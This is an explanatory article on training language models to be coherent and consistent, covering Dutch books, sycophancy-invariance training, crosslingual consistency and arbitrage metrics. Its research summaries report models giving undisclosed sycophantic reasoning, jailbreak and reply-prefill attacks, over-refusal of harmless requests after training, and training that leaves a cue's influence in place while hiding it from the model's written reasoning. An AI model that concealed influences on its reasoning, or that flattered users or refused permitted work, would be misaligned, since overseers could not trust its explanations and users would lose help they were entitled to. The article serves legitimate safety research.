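# Training AI systems to obey rationality axioms, and whether this makes them predictable

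## Rationality axioms and how they become a training loss

Probability theory and decision theory are formal theories of rational thought. Probability theory covers degrees of belief, such as 70% confidence that it will rain tomorrow, and decision theory covers choices between options, some of them risky. Both start from short lists of axioms, which are conditions that a rational agent's beliefs or choices should meet whatever the agent believes or wants. A set of beliefs or choices is coherent if it satisfies a given list of axioms. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out much of the theory between the 1920s and the 1940s, with humans in mind.

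In recent years researchers have applied the same axioms to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. For example, the probabilities a model gives for rain tomorrow and for a dry day should add up to 100%. Anyone can check this without knowing tomorrow's weather, so developers can use the size of the mismatch as a training loss, a number that training reduces by adjusting the model. This is one form of consistency training, in which a model learns to give outputs that agree across related inputs, usually with its own outputs as targets. Advocates hope this will improve the model's answers and make its behaviour easier to predict and check.

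### Probability and the Dutch book

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three axioms of probability. No claim has a probability below zero, so it is a mistake to pay to get rid of a lottery ticket that can win money but cannot lose it. A claim that is true by logic alone has probability one, so a witness who is only 95% sure that "he did it or he didn't" violates this axiom. Under the third and most important axiom, additivity, if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

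A manager who assigns a 60% probability to finishing a project on time and 60% to finishing it late violates additivity. So does a person who is more confident that a stranger is over six feet tall than that the stranger is over five feet, an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. The probability that the stranger is over five feet is the probability that they are over six feet plus the probability that they are over five feet but not over six, and the second probability cannot be negative.

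The traditional argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at the agent's own odds that loses the agent money whatever happens. In an example from a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. The agent will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 and exactly one pays out, so the agent is certain to lose two cents. De Finetti and others proved that odds that break the axioms always allow a Dutch book, and that odds that satisfy them allow none, at least when the number of bets is finite.

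Philosophers have objected that an incoherent agent may never suffer the loss, because it can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek added that someone could also reverse the bets and give the agent a sure gain. The philosopher James Joyce made another argument that doesn't involve bets, and *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI. It relies on the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. The manager who gives both claims 60% scores 0.16 on the one that turns out true and 0.36 on the one that turns out false, for a total of 0.52. Giving both 50% would have scored a total of 0.50, whichever was true. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens.

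### Preferences and the money pump

The standard axioms for choices are the four that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They concern preferences over gambles as well as sure things.

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether people must be able to rank making two more people literate against letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone torn between two careers will often stay torn after one employer adds $100 to the salary, but if they were exactly indifferent, the $100 would decide it. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness.

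Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But the drinker can tell one lump from three, and likes three better. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which violates transitivity.

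Continuity concerns an option that lies between a worse one and a better one. As *VNM Theorem*, an explanatory page on the forum LessWrong, glosses it, some probability "hits any point between two gambles": mix the worse and the better option in the right proportion and the mixture is exactly as good as the middle one. A person who likes $10 better than nothing, but would refuse it at any risk of death, however tiny, violates continuity. (The same person may well cross a busy road to collect $10.)

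Independence means that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in place of A. People often violate this axiom, as the economist Maurice Allais showed with choices like these. Many people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000, yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 34% chance of receiving the chosen option and a 66% chance of receiving nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both cases.

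The counterpart of the Dutch book is the money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is so much higher, and pays the dean $20 to switch. The candidate then pays another $20 to switch to an associate professorship at $5,500, which is more prestigious for only slightly less pay. For the same reason, the candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate one and pays a third $20 to switch back. The candidate now has the original offer but is $60 poorer, and the same trades can be repeated.

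Gustafsson grants that a candidate who saw all three offers coming would decline to play, but he constructs other money pumps that work against agents who know the whole sequence in advance. He finds compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

### Representation theorems

A training method needs more than a reason to obey the axioms. It also needs to know what an agent that obeys them looks like, and representation theorems supply the answer. A representation theorem is a proof that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some probability or utility function accounts for it. (A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it.)

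In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1, Bangkok must have the value 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when all the outcomes can be given values such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. De Finetti's result is the counterpart for beliefs.

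The economist Isaiah Andrews built a training proposal on this "if and only if". In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) points out that if a model's answers to a batch of questions pass the check, some probability or utility function fits them all, so no further test of the same answers could show that the model is irrational. Nobody has to choose that function in advance. The classic theorems assume preferences over every conceivable option, so Andrews uses later versions that economists developed for finite sets of observed choices.

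### The recipe

Turning an axiom into a loss takes four steps.

1. Generate related questions whose logical connection is known from the start. For example: how likely is rain tomorrow in Boston, how likely is rain in both Boston and New York, and how likely is rain in Boston but not in New York?
2. Put the questions to the model and collect its answers. Suppose they are 60%, 30% and 20%.
3. Compute a violation penalty, a number that is zero when the axioms hold and measures how far the answers break them. Here 30% and 20% should add up to 60% and fall ten points short. Andrews derives the penalty for beliefs from the Dutch book, as the profit a bettor could lock in for each dollar staked.
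4. Adjust the model to reduce a combined loss, then repeat with fresh questions:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation penalty

The task loss is the model's original training objective, such as predicting text or giving helpful answers. The weight λ sets how much task performance the developer will trade for coherence. The task loss is still needed because a model that answered 0% to all three weather questions would have a penalty of zero but be useless as a forecaster.

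The result also depends on elicitation, the procedure used to get a probability or choice from a model, including the wording, format, language and role. Andrews advises giving the model one role for each batch, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear why answers given in different roles should be consistent. Within a role, the same problem should appear in several wordings, and contradictions between the answers count as violations. A second model could search for questions on which the first contradicts itself.

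Such a loss has more to correct for some rules than for others. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of forecasting bias, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on English questions, and none ever rated a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. On dose-response questions, where a larger dose should not make an effect less likely, the same models got the order backwards 29% to 33% of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most models but much weaker results on the rule that adding an irrelevant option should not change a choice. Models with a strong bias towards an option's label or position did worst, so part of the apparent incoherence comes from the format of the question. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models that write out their thinking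 before answering satisfy the four preference axioms more often than models that do not.

Developers can also enforce the axioms without adding a penalty to the loss. They can have the model produce many answers, keep the sets that agree, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on this small selection. They can also use agreement as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is useful when the model writes its probability as text, because the error signal from a loss cannot pass directly back through written words to the model's parameters. Or they can leave the model unchanged and discard or repair conflicting answers as it produces them. This can guarantee agreement among the answers it covers, but it does not make the model itself more coherent.

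### Failures as broken relations between answers

The rationality axioms are a special case of self-consistency requirements, which constrain how a model's answers relate to each other. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training misses inconsistencies because it scores each answer by itself. For example, a model may tell one user that a poem is good and another that it is bad, depending on what each user seems to think. Each answer may look reasonable separately, even though the two contradict each other.

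The framework pairs a relation between inputs with the relation that should then hold between the outputs. A scoring function gives 0 when the outputs relate as they should and −1 when they don't, and training raises the average score. Sometimes the outputs should match, as when two questions differ only in wording or in the opinion the user reveals. In other cases they should differ in a specific way. If a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should now reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Pres and colleagues extend the idea to what a model reports about itself. A model that says it would refuse one request and grant another should then do so.

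One objection is that this only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to decide which answers ought to agree and find the sets of inputs. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers fit together is easier than writing the right answer. That is plainly true for a claim and its negation, which a few lines of code can check. It is less clear for two long pieces of advice, where the judge would probably be another language model with its own faults. Andrews's proposal partly answers the objection, because a representation theorem determines which relations to impose on beliefs and choices. Pres and colleagues also concede that consistency could make a model rigid where it ought to respond to context, and they do not want models to be perfectly consistent.

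### Legibility, and what coherence leaves out

Pres and colleagues expect consistent models to be "not only more predictable, but more auditable", though their position paper contains no experiment testing this. A coherent agent should be more legible, meaning that an overseer can predict its behaviour in new situations from a modest number of observations, because each answer implies others. If the agent gives rain a 70% chance, it must give a dry day 30% and rain with thunder no more than 70%. If its choices follow its beliefs, it will also accept an even-money bet on rain. An overseer can also detect some errors without knowing the right answer. For example, an agent that gives 60% to both a claim and its negation has made a mistake, whichever is true.

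Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well some of a model's answers predict its others. They asked nine models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of its answers to a case and used that number to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weak models were much harder to predict. Smolin and Wilder did not train the models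 themselves, so their results show that capability, coherence and predictability rise together, but not whether training on a violation penalty would produce the same predictability.

Coherence is also easy to mistake for accuracy, calibration or good values. A forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance and a dry day a 50% chance every evening is perfectly coherent, because the two probabilities sum to one. But the forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 every day, much worse than the 0.01 of a colleague who gives rain a 90% chance before wet days and a 10% chance before dry ones. The same 50% forecasts are perfectly calibrated where it rains on half of all days, since the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but badly miscalibrated in a desert. Someone has to know the actual weather to detect poor accuracy or calibration. Coherence also doesn't determine whether the forecasts are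 used to protect a harvest or to swindle farmers. Andrews says that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and values.

Always answering 50% is coherent only because the forecaster is judging a claim and its negation. If the forecaster gave 50% to each of three horses in a race that only one can win, the probabilities would add up to 150%, and a bettor could easily make a Dutch book against the forecaster.

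### Whether language models have beliefs

A developer can compute a violation penalty from a model's answers alone, without taking a view on whether the model believes them. But people disagree about whether the axioms are a fair standard for those answers.

Hofweber and colleagues think that whether coherence norms apply to a language model depends on its training. A model trained only to predict text is meant to match its data, and since text from the internet contradicts itself, a model that contradicts itself may be predicting well. Once developers also reward truthful answers, representing the truth becomes part of the purpose of the model's internal states, and coherence norms apply to it as they do to people. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can only reward what the raters believe is true, which weakens the argument. They also propose a way to measure a model's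 strength of belief, though it fails for a model that can lie. The method is to ask the model whether a claim is true, then divide its probability of saying yes by its combined probability of saying yes or no. If the probabilities are 0.6 for yes and 0.2 for no, the strength of belief is 0.75.

Sceptics stress how easily these supposed beliefs shift. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes them as far more dependent on context than the beliefs of humans or animals, because a model readily takes a description of a situation as a cue to play a part. It also accepts that attributing beliefs to a model often yields useful predictions. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five firm commitments, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They used appeals to friendship and general scepticism,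 but offered no counter-evidence. Models gave up the commitments in some conversations, although some newer models held out for longer. Because the researchers were searching for such conversations, their results are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

Smolin and Wilder start from the more permissive view that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them predicts its actions well enough. Their strongest models meet that standard. But they found that beliefs vary between runs of the same model. They had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A penalty for inconsistency between answers from separate conversations will therefore penalize some of this variation along with any lasting contradiction in the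 model.

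## Training a model to give the same answer when only the wording changes

The simplest consistency requirement is invariance, which means a certain change to the prompt should leave the answer unchanged. Pres and colleagues write this as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is a prompt, g is the change and f gives the model's answer. If g turns "What is the capital of Italy?" into "Which city is Italy's capital?", the answer should be Rome both times. Language models often violate invariance, partly because they learn by predicting text, and the wording of a prompt helps predict what comes next.

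In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 paraphrased sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact. They found that all the models they tested were poor at giving the same answer when the wording changed. They also proposed a training method that made a model more consistent.

Later work has focused on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Here g adds a remark to the prompt, such as which answer the user favours. If the remark is irrelevant to the question, the answer should stay the same. Researchers have trained for this in two main ways, by matching either the model's answers or its internal activations with and without the remark.

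### Matching the answers

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method with three steps.

1. Give the model a clean prompt, which contains no misleading cue, and record its answer, including any reasoning it writes out.
2. Add a cue that points towards one of the possible answers.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the prompt with the cue.

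The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

loss = −log P(clean answer | prompt with cue)

Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4" and the model answers B. The developer then puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of the question. If the model gives B a probability of 0.4, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. Training adjusts the model until B is likely again. At a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. For a longer answer, the loss is the sum of such terms, one for each word or piece of a word.

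This training doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the model answers a question wrongly without the cue, it learns to give the same wrong answer when the cue is present. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

They applied the method to GPT-3.5, which readily produced arguments for whichever answer the prompt favoured. Asked about oil spills, it wrote that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt hinted at another option, it wrote that oil breaks down and leaves plants with more nutrients. It almost never mentioned these hints, so someone who read only one of the two arguments would have had little reason for suspicion.

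Before training, GPT-3.5 chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. Training reduced this effect to 3 points. Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on its own answers to prompts without biasing cues, and it still showed an effect of 16 points. They then tested eight kinds of cue that were not in the training data, such as worked examples with wrong answers and irrelevant facts about one of the options. Training reduced the average effect of these cues from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control.

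The training did not make the model less sensitive to wording in general. When Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten paraphrased versions, the trained model's answers varied at least as much as before. Training also barely changed the effect of option order, which was 51 points before and 49 after. The method cannot target that effect because it requires a clean prompt, and the options always appear in some order.

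### Matching the activations

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to make the activations the same with and without the cue. They first did this by direct replacement. As the small model Gemma 2 2B read a prompt with a cue, they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the cue. The share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%.

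Overwriting activations is impractical in ordinary use, because it requires a clean version of every prompt. Activation consistency training instead teaches the model to produce the clean activations itself. The loss is a squared distance:

loss = average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the list of activations in the model being trained, and h₀ is the list from a frozen copy of the original model. Since the copy never changes, training can only move the activations for the cued prompt towards those for the clean prompt.

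In the arithmetic example, both prompts end with the same text, "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4", so the method compares activations at each token of that text. Suppose each list of activations held two numbers, and at the final token they were (1.0, 0.5) for the clean prompt and (0.4, 1.3) for the prompt with the user's remark. The squared distance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.0. If training moves the second list to (0.9, 0.6), the distance falls to 0.02. The loss doesn't use the answer B. The hope is that a model in nearly the same internal state will give the same answer.

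Irpan and colleagues compare only the longest ending that the two prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. When a cue comes at the end of a prompt, the shared ending may be little more than an end marker, which makes the method weaker against such cues.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, all made by Google. In one experiment on sycophancy, they trained the models to disregard a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with and without such suggestions.

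The other experiment used adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will grant it. For training, the researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but granted the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They also measured how often the models answered harmless requests that look harmful.

As a comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on a static set of good answers that older models had written. The results for two of the models, in percent, were:

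| Model and training | Resists wrong suggestion | Exam accuracy | Grants harmful request | Answers harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 67.8 | 81.4 | 76.4 | 97.1 |
| Matching answers | 79.5 | 82.3 | 11.0 | 89.4 |
| Matching activations | 80.1 | 83.3 | 56.3 | 100.0 |
| Static answers | 73.0 | 79.7 | 6.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Matching answers | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
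| Matching activations | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| Static answers | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 87.5 |

The two consistency methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, with clear gains on Gemma and small ones on Gemini, which had less room to improve. Matching answers worked far better than the other method against adversarial prompts, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this, though they did not try it. The test contained only 105 harmless requests, all written to resemble harmful ones, so the rate of needless refusals would be lower in ordinary use.

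The main practical argument for consistency training is that the model supplies its own up-to-date training data, whereas static answers from an older model may reduce a newer model's abilities to the older one's level. This clearly happened in the sycophancy experiment, where the static answers came from GPT-3.5 and Gemini's exam accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the experiment with adversarial prompts, the static answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the results were mixed. Gemini granted more harmful requests than it did after training to match its own answers, but it also answered more of the harmless ones. Fresh data therefore seems to matter most when the old data comes from a much weaker model. Fresh data also helps when a developer changes the rules for what a model should refuse, because a static set of answers reflects the old rules until someone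 rewrites it.

The two methods also change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues found that training Gemma 3 4B to match answers moved its activations on the paired prompts further apart, while training it to match activations barely reduced the loss on its answers. Training Gemini on both losses at once did no better than training it to match answers alone.

Both methods take the model's behaviour on clean prompts as the standard, so Irpan and colleagues filtered their data for plain requests that the model refused. Africa and Mani (2026) showed in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that if a model already misbehaves on clean prompts, consistency training can strengthen the misbehaviour.

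### More internal targets and more faults

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step, which then processes the result for each token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried matching each of these between clean and cued prompts. For attention, the loss measures how differently the model spreads its attention over the earlier text. For the feed-forward step, it measures the angle between the activations on the two prompts. On average across five models, sycophancy cues that were not in the training data kept about 2% of their original effect after attention matching and 19% after feed-forward matching. Both methods did substantially better than matching answers.

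The ranking of the methods reversed when Gautam and colleagues tested other faults. Some attacks write the opening words of the model's reply, so that it seems to have agreed already. Training the model to match its answers eliminated the effect of these attacks, but the internal methods had almost no training signal, because a model reads from left to right and its activations on the prompt are the same whatever text follows.

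In a second test, a user repeatedly rejected Gemma's work, and its replies began to resemble distress. Matching answers nearly eliminated this, while all the internal methods made it worse. In a third test, a prompt listed harmless biographical facts that together pointed to a notorious person, and the model began to answer as that person. Matching answers and matching the feed-forward step both prevented this, but matching the feed-forward step also damaged the model's answers about harmless figures.

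In a summary on LessWrong, Gautam and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using internal targets for faults that come from text added around a prompt, where each token of the original prompt has a clean counterpart. They suggest matching answers when the fault develops over a reply or conversation.

They also used Gemma 3 27B to test whether training against one fault helps with others. Training the model to match answers on adversarial prompts cut the effect of sycophancy cues by more than half. But training it to stay calm under rejection raised its rate of granting harmful requests from 49% to 87%. It had apparently learned to keep helping under pressure, even when the request was harmful.

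The same experiments also cast some doubt on the method's reliability. After training directly on adversarial prompts, the model still granted 51% of harmful requests, no better than before, although Irpan and colleagues had cut the rate from 76% to 11% on a model of the same name and size. The benefit evidently depends on details of the training data and the test.

Training a model to match its whole answer to the clean prompt can also teach it not to mention the cue, even when the cue still sways it, because the clean prompt contains no cue to mention. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this in both models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. On questions where the cue had changed the answer, the models mentioned it much less often after training. This makes the cases where the cue still sways the model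 harder to catch by reading its reasoning.

Their alternative is to match how often a behaviour occurs and leave the rest of the answer free. Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer to the cued prompt this reward:

reward = −(rate with cue − rate without cue) × (T − rate with cue)

T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. As the two rates converge, the rewards shrink to zero.

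On kinds of cue outside the training data, this reduced sycophancy in Llama as much as matching answers did, and in GPT OSS it reduced sycophancy more. The models mostly kept mentioning the cues, although GPT OSS less often mentioned the cue it had trained on. The method needed only 64 training questions, but the model had to answer each one 256 times. The method can also work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average. That might reduce the effect of the order of answer options, but all the experiments used a clean prompt.

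### The same answer in 26 languages

Translation is a more drastic change of wording, and models often give conflicting answers to the same question in different languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed a method called direct consistency optimisation, which trains a model towards a compromise between its answers in two languages. For each possible answer, the target is:

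target score = log P₀(answer | prompt) + β × log P₀(translated answer | translated prompt)

P₀ is the original model's probability, and β sets how closely the answers in one language should follow those in the other. The loss sums the absolute differences between the model's scores for the possible answers and these targets.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Italy gives Rome 80% and Paris 20% in English, but Rome 40% and Paris 60% in Swahili. With β = 1, adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.32 for Rome and 0.12 for Paris. Scaling these to add up to 100% gives Rome 73% and Paris 27% in both languages. The Swahili answer changes from Paris to Rome because the model was more confident in English.

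This can make a model more accurate without anyone supplying the right answers. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B spread its probability more widely over the options on questions it got wrong, so the compromise tends to favour the language in which the model knows the answer. In one experiment, they trained each of five models on 12 languages together, using a translated version of MMLU. The models then ranked the options more similarly across languages, with a similarity score rising by 3 to 11 points out of 100. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 9.6 points outside English and did not fall in English. Their experiments covered nine models and 26 languages in total.

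The results for English and Swahili show how little the consistency score reveals about accuracy. The score started at 49.4, and Liu and colleagues tried three settings of β:

| Setting | Consistency score | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English follows Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili follows English | 56.6 | about 0 | +4.2 |

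The setting with the highest consistency did the most damage. To choose a good setting, a developer needs to know beforehand that the model is more accurate in English, and can't learn this from the consistency loss.

### Deciding which differences should not matter

All of these methods require someone to decide which differences between prompts are irrelevant. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. If the user adds "I'm sure it's fine", the medical advice should stay the same, and a model that becomes more reassuring is being sycophantic. If the user adds "I take warfarin", the advice should change, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of serious bleeding. A consistency loss would penalise a change of answer equally in both cases unless someone had kept the warfarin prompt out of the training data.

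Under the formal definitions, the developer must decide which differences between prompts should change the answer. Pres and colleagues define invariance to a user's background using paired prompts that keep everything relevant to the task, which assumes that someone can tell what is relevant. For questions on which groups of users have different values, they propose the opposite requirement, that the answers should differ. They add that users should state their own values and that a model should not infer them from attributes such as race. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that the correct answer may differ between languages, because it can depend on the culture in which someone asks. A question about which emergency number to call, for instance, may need a different answer in Swedish than in Japanese.

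A user's opinion can also be evidence. *BASIL* (2025), a method for assessing sycophancy, uses Bayes' rule to determine how far such evidence should shift a model's stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 10%, and the user then says they favour A. If users favour A 60% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, the probability should rise to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or about 18%. It should stay at 10% only if users are equally likely to favour A whether or not it is right.

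Invariance is the correct response to a remark that carries no information. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answers in their training data at random, so those suggestions carried no information. Real users often know something about the subject they are asking about, so their suggestions can be informative. Using Bayes' rule to weigh those suggestions instead is difficult because nobody usually knows how reliable a particular user is.

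Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give evidence that overcorrection is a real danger. They compared how often models adopted an answer that the user suggested with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus was much less sycophantic by this measure. But Opus also adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

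Attempts to reduce sycophancy within a single model also made it less willing to accept reliable corrections. Instructions that warned only against deferring to the user had this effect. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights (out of billions) to zero, having selected them using only examples of sycophancy. The models then became less likely to accept correct answers from reliable sources, which suggests that the two behaviours share some mechanisms.

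Shapira and colleagues did not test consistency training, so it may be more selective than these interventions, but there are some signs that it has a similar drawback. Chua and colleagues found that after training, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much, and that their tests were not thorough enough to rule this out.

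One remedy would be to train on both sorts of remark, with the clean answer as the target after "I'm sure it's fine" and a revised answer after "I take warfarin". Someone would then have to sort the remarks and write or check the revised answers, which would make the method less appealing. Many remarks would also be hard to sort. If a user claims to be a pharmacist, the model has some reason to defer to them about ibuprofen, but how much depends on whether the claim is believable and what could happen if it is false.

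## Measuring incoherent probabilities, and whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

A developer who trains a model to ignore changes of wording must first judge which changes are irrelevant. Checking probabilities takes less judgement, because once the developer knows that one question is the negation of another, or that one event includes another, the axioms determine how the two answers must relate. Two scores measure violations by treating the model's probabilities as prices for bets and calculating how much someone could make without risk by betting at those prices.

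Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, but coherent models might tend to be more accurate, and making a model's forecasts coherent might make them more accurate. The evidence is much stronger for the correlation than for the improvement.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. At those probabilities, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents, and so does a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells half a ticket on each collects 60 cents, pays out 50 cents whether or not the event happens, and keeps 10 cents.

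Andrews extends this to any number of events. For each event, the bettor picks a stake b, which is the number of tickets to buy, or to sell if b is negative. If p is the model's probability, the profit on that event is b × (1 − p) if it happens and −b × p if it doesn't. The score is:

guaranteed profit = max over stakes of (min over possible outcomes of total profit)

The sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1, because without a limit the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. In the example, the best stakes are −0.5 and −0.5. The bettor loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on the ticket that pays out and gains 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on the other, so the score is 0.1.

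Finding the best stakes means solving a linear program, a problem whose goal and constraints involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. Standard software solves linear programs quickly, but this one needs a constraint for every possible combination of outcomes, and ten unrelated yes-or-no events already have 1,024 combinations.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the score also equals the smallest change that would make the model's answers coherent, meaning the smallest number d for which some coherent set of probabilities lies within d of every answer. If the prices were coherent, the bettor's average profit under those same probabilities would be zero. Changing each price by at most d, with total stakes of at most 1, adds at most d to that average. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit, so the score is at most d. The bettor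 can always guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such d, by a standard theorem about linear programs. In the example, lowering both answers by 0.1 makes them coherent, and the score is 0.1.

The score depends on which questions the developer asks, and adding a question can raise it but never lower it. If a model contradicts itself about two unrelated matters, the score reflects only the worse contradiction, because the bettor puts the whole stake on that one.

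### The arbitrage metric

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) imagine a different market, where an automated market maker sets the price for each question at the model's probability, f. A trader may move the price to any new value, p, and receives log(p/f) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee across a set of related questions.

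For an event and its negation, the formula follows in a few steps. Let the model's probabilities be f for the event and g for the negation, and let the trader move the prices to p and 1 − p. The trader's profit is then:

- log(p/f) + log(p/(1 − g)) if the event happens
- log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) + log((1 − p)/g) if it doesn't

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the best guarantee comes from the p that makes them equal. Solving for it gives:

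arbitrage metric = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

When f and g add up to 1, the expression in the outer brackets is 1 and the metric is zero. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, and the metric is −2 log(√0.2 + √0.3), or about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues use this value as the threshold for failing a check, to avoid counting small random differences. For 0.6 and 0.6, the metric is about 0.04.

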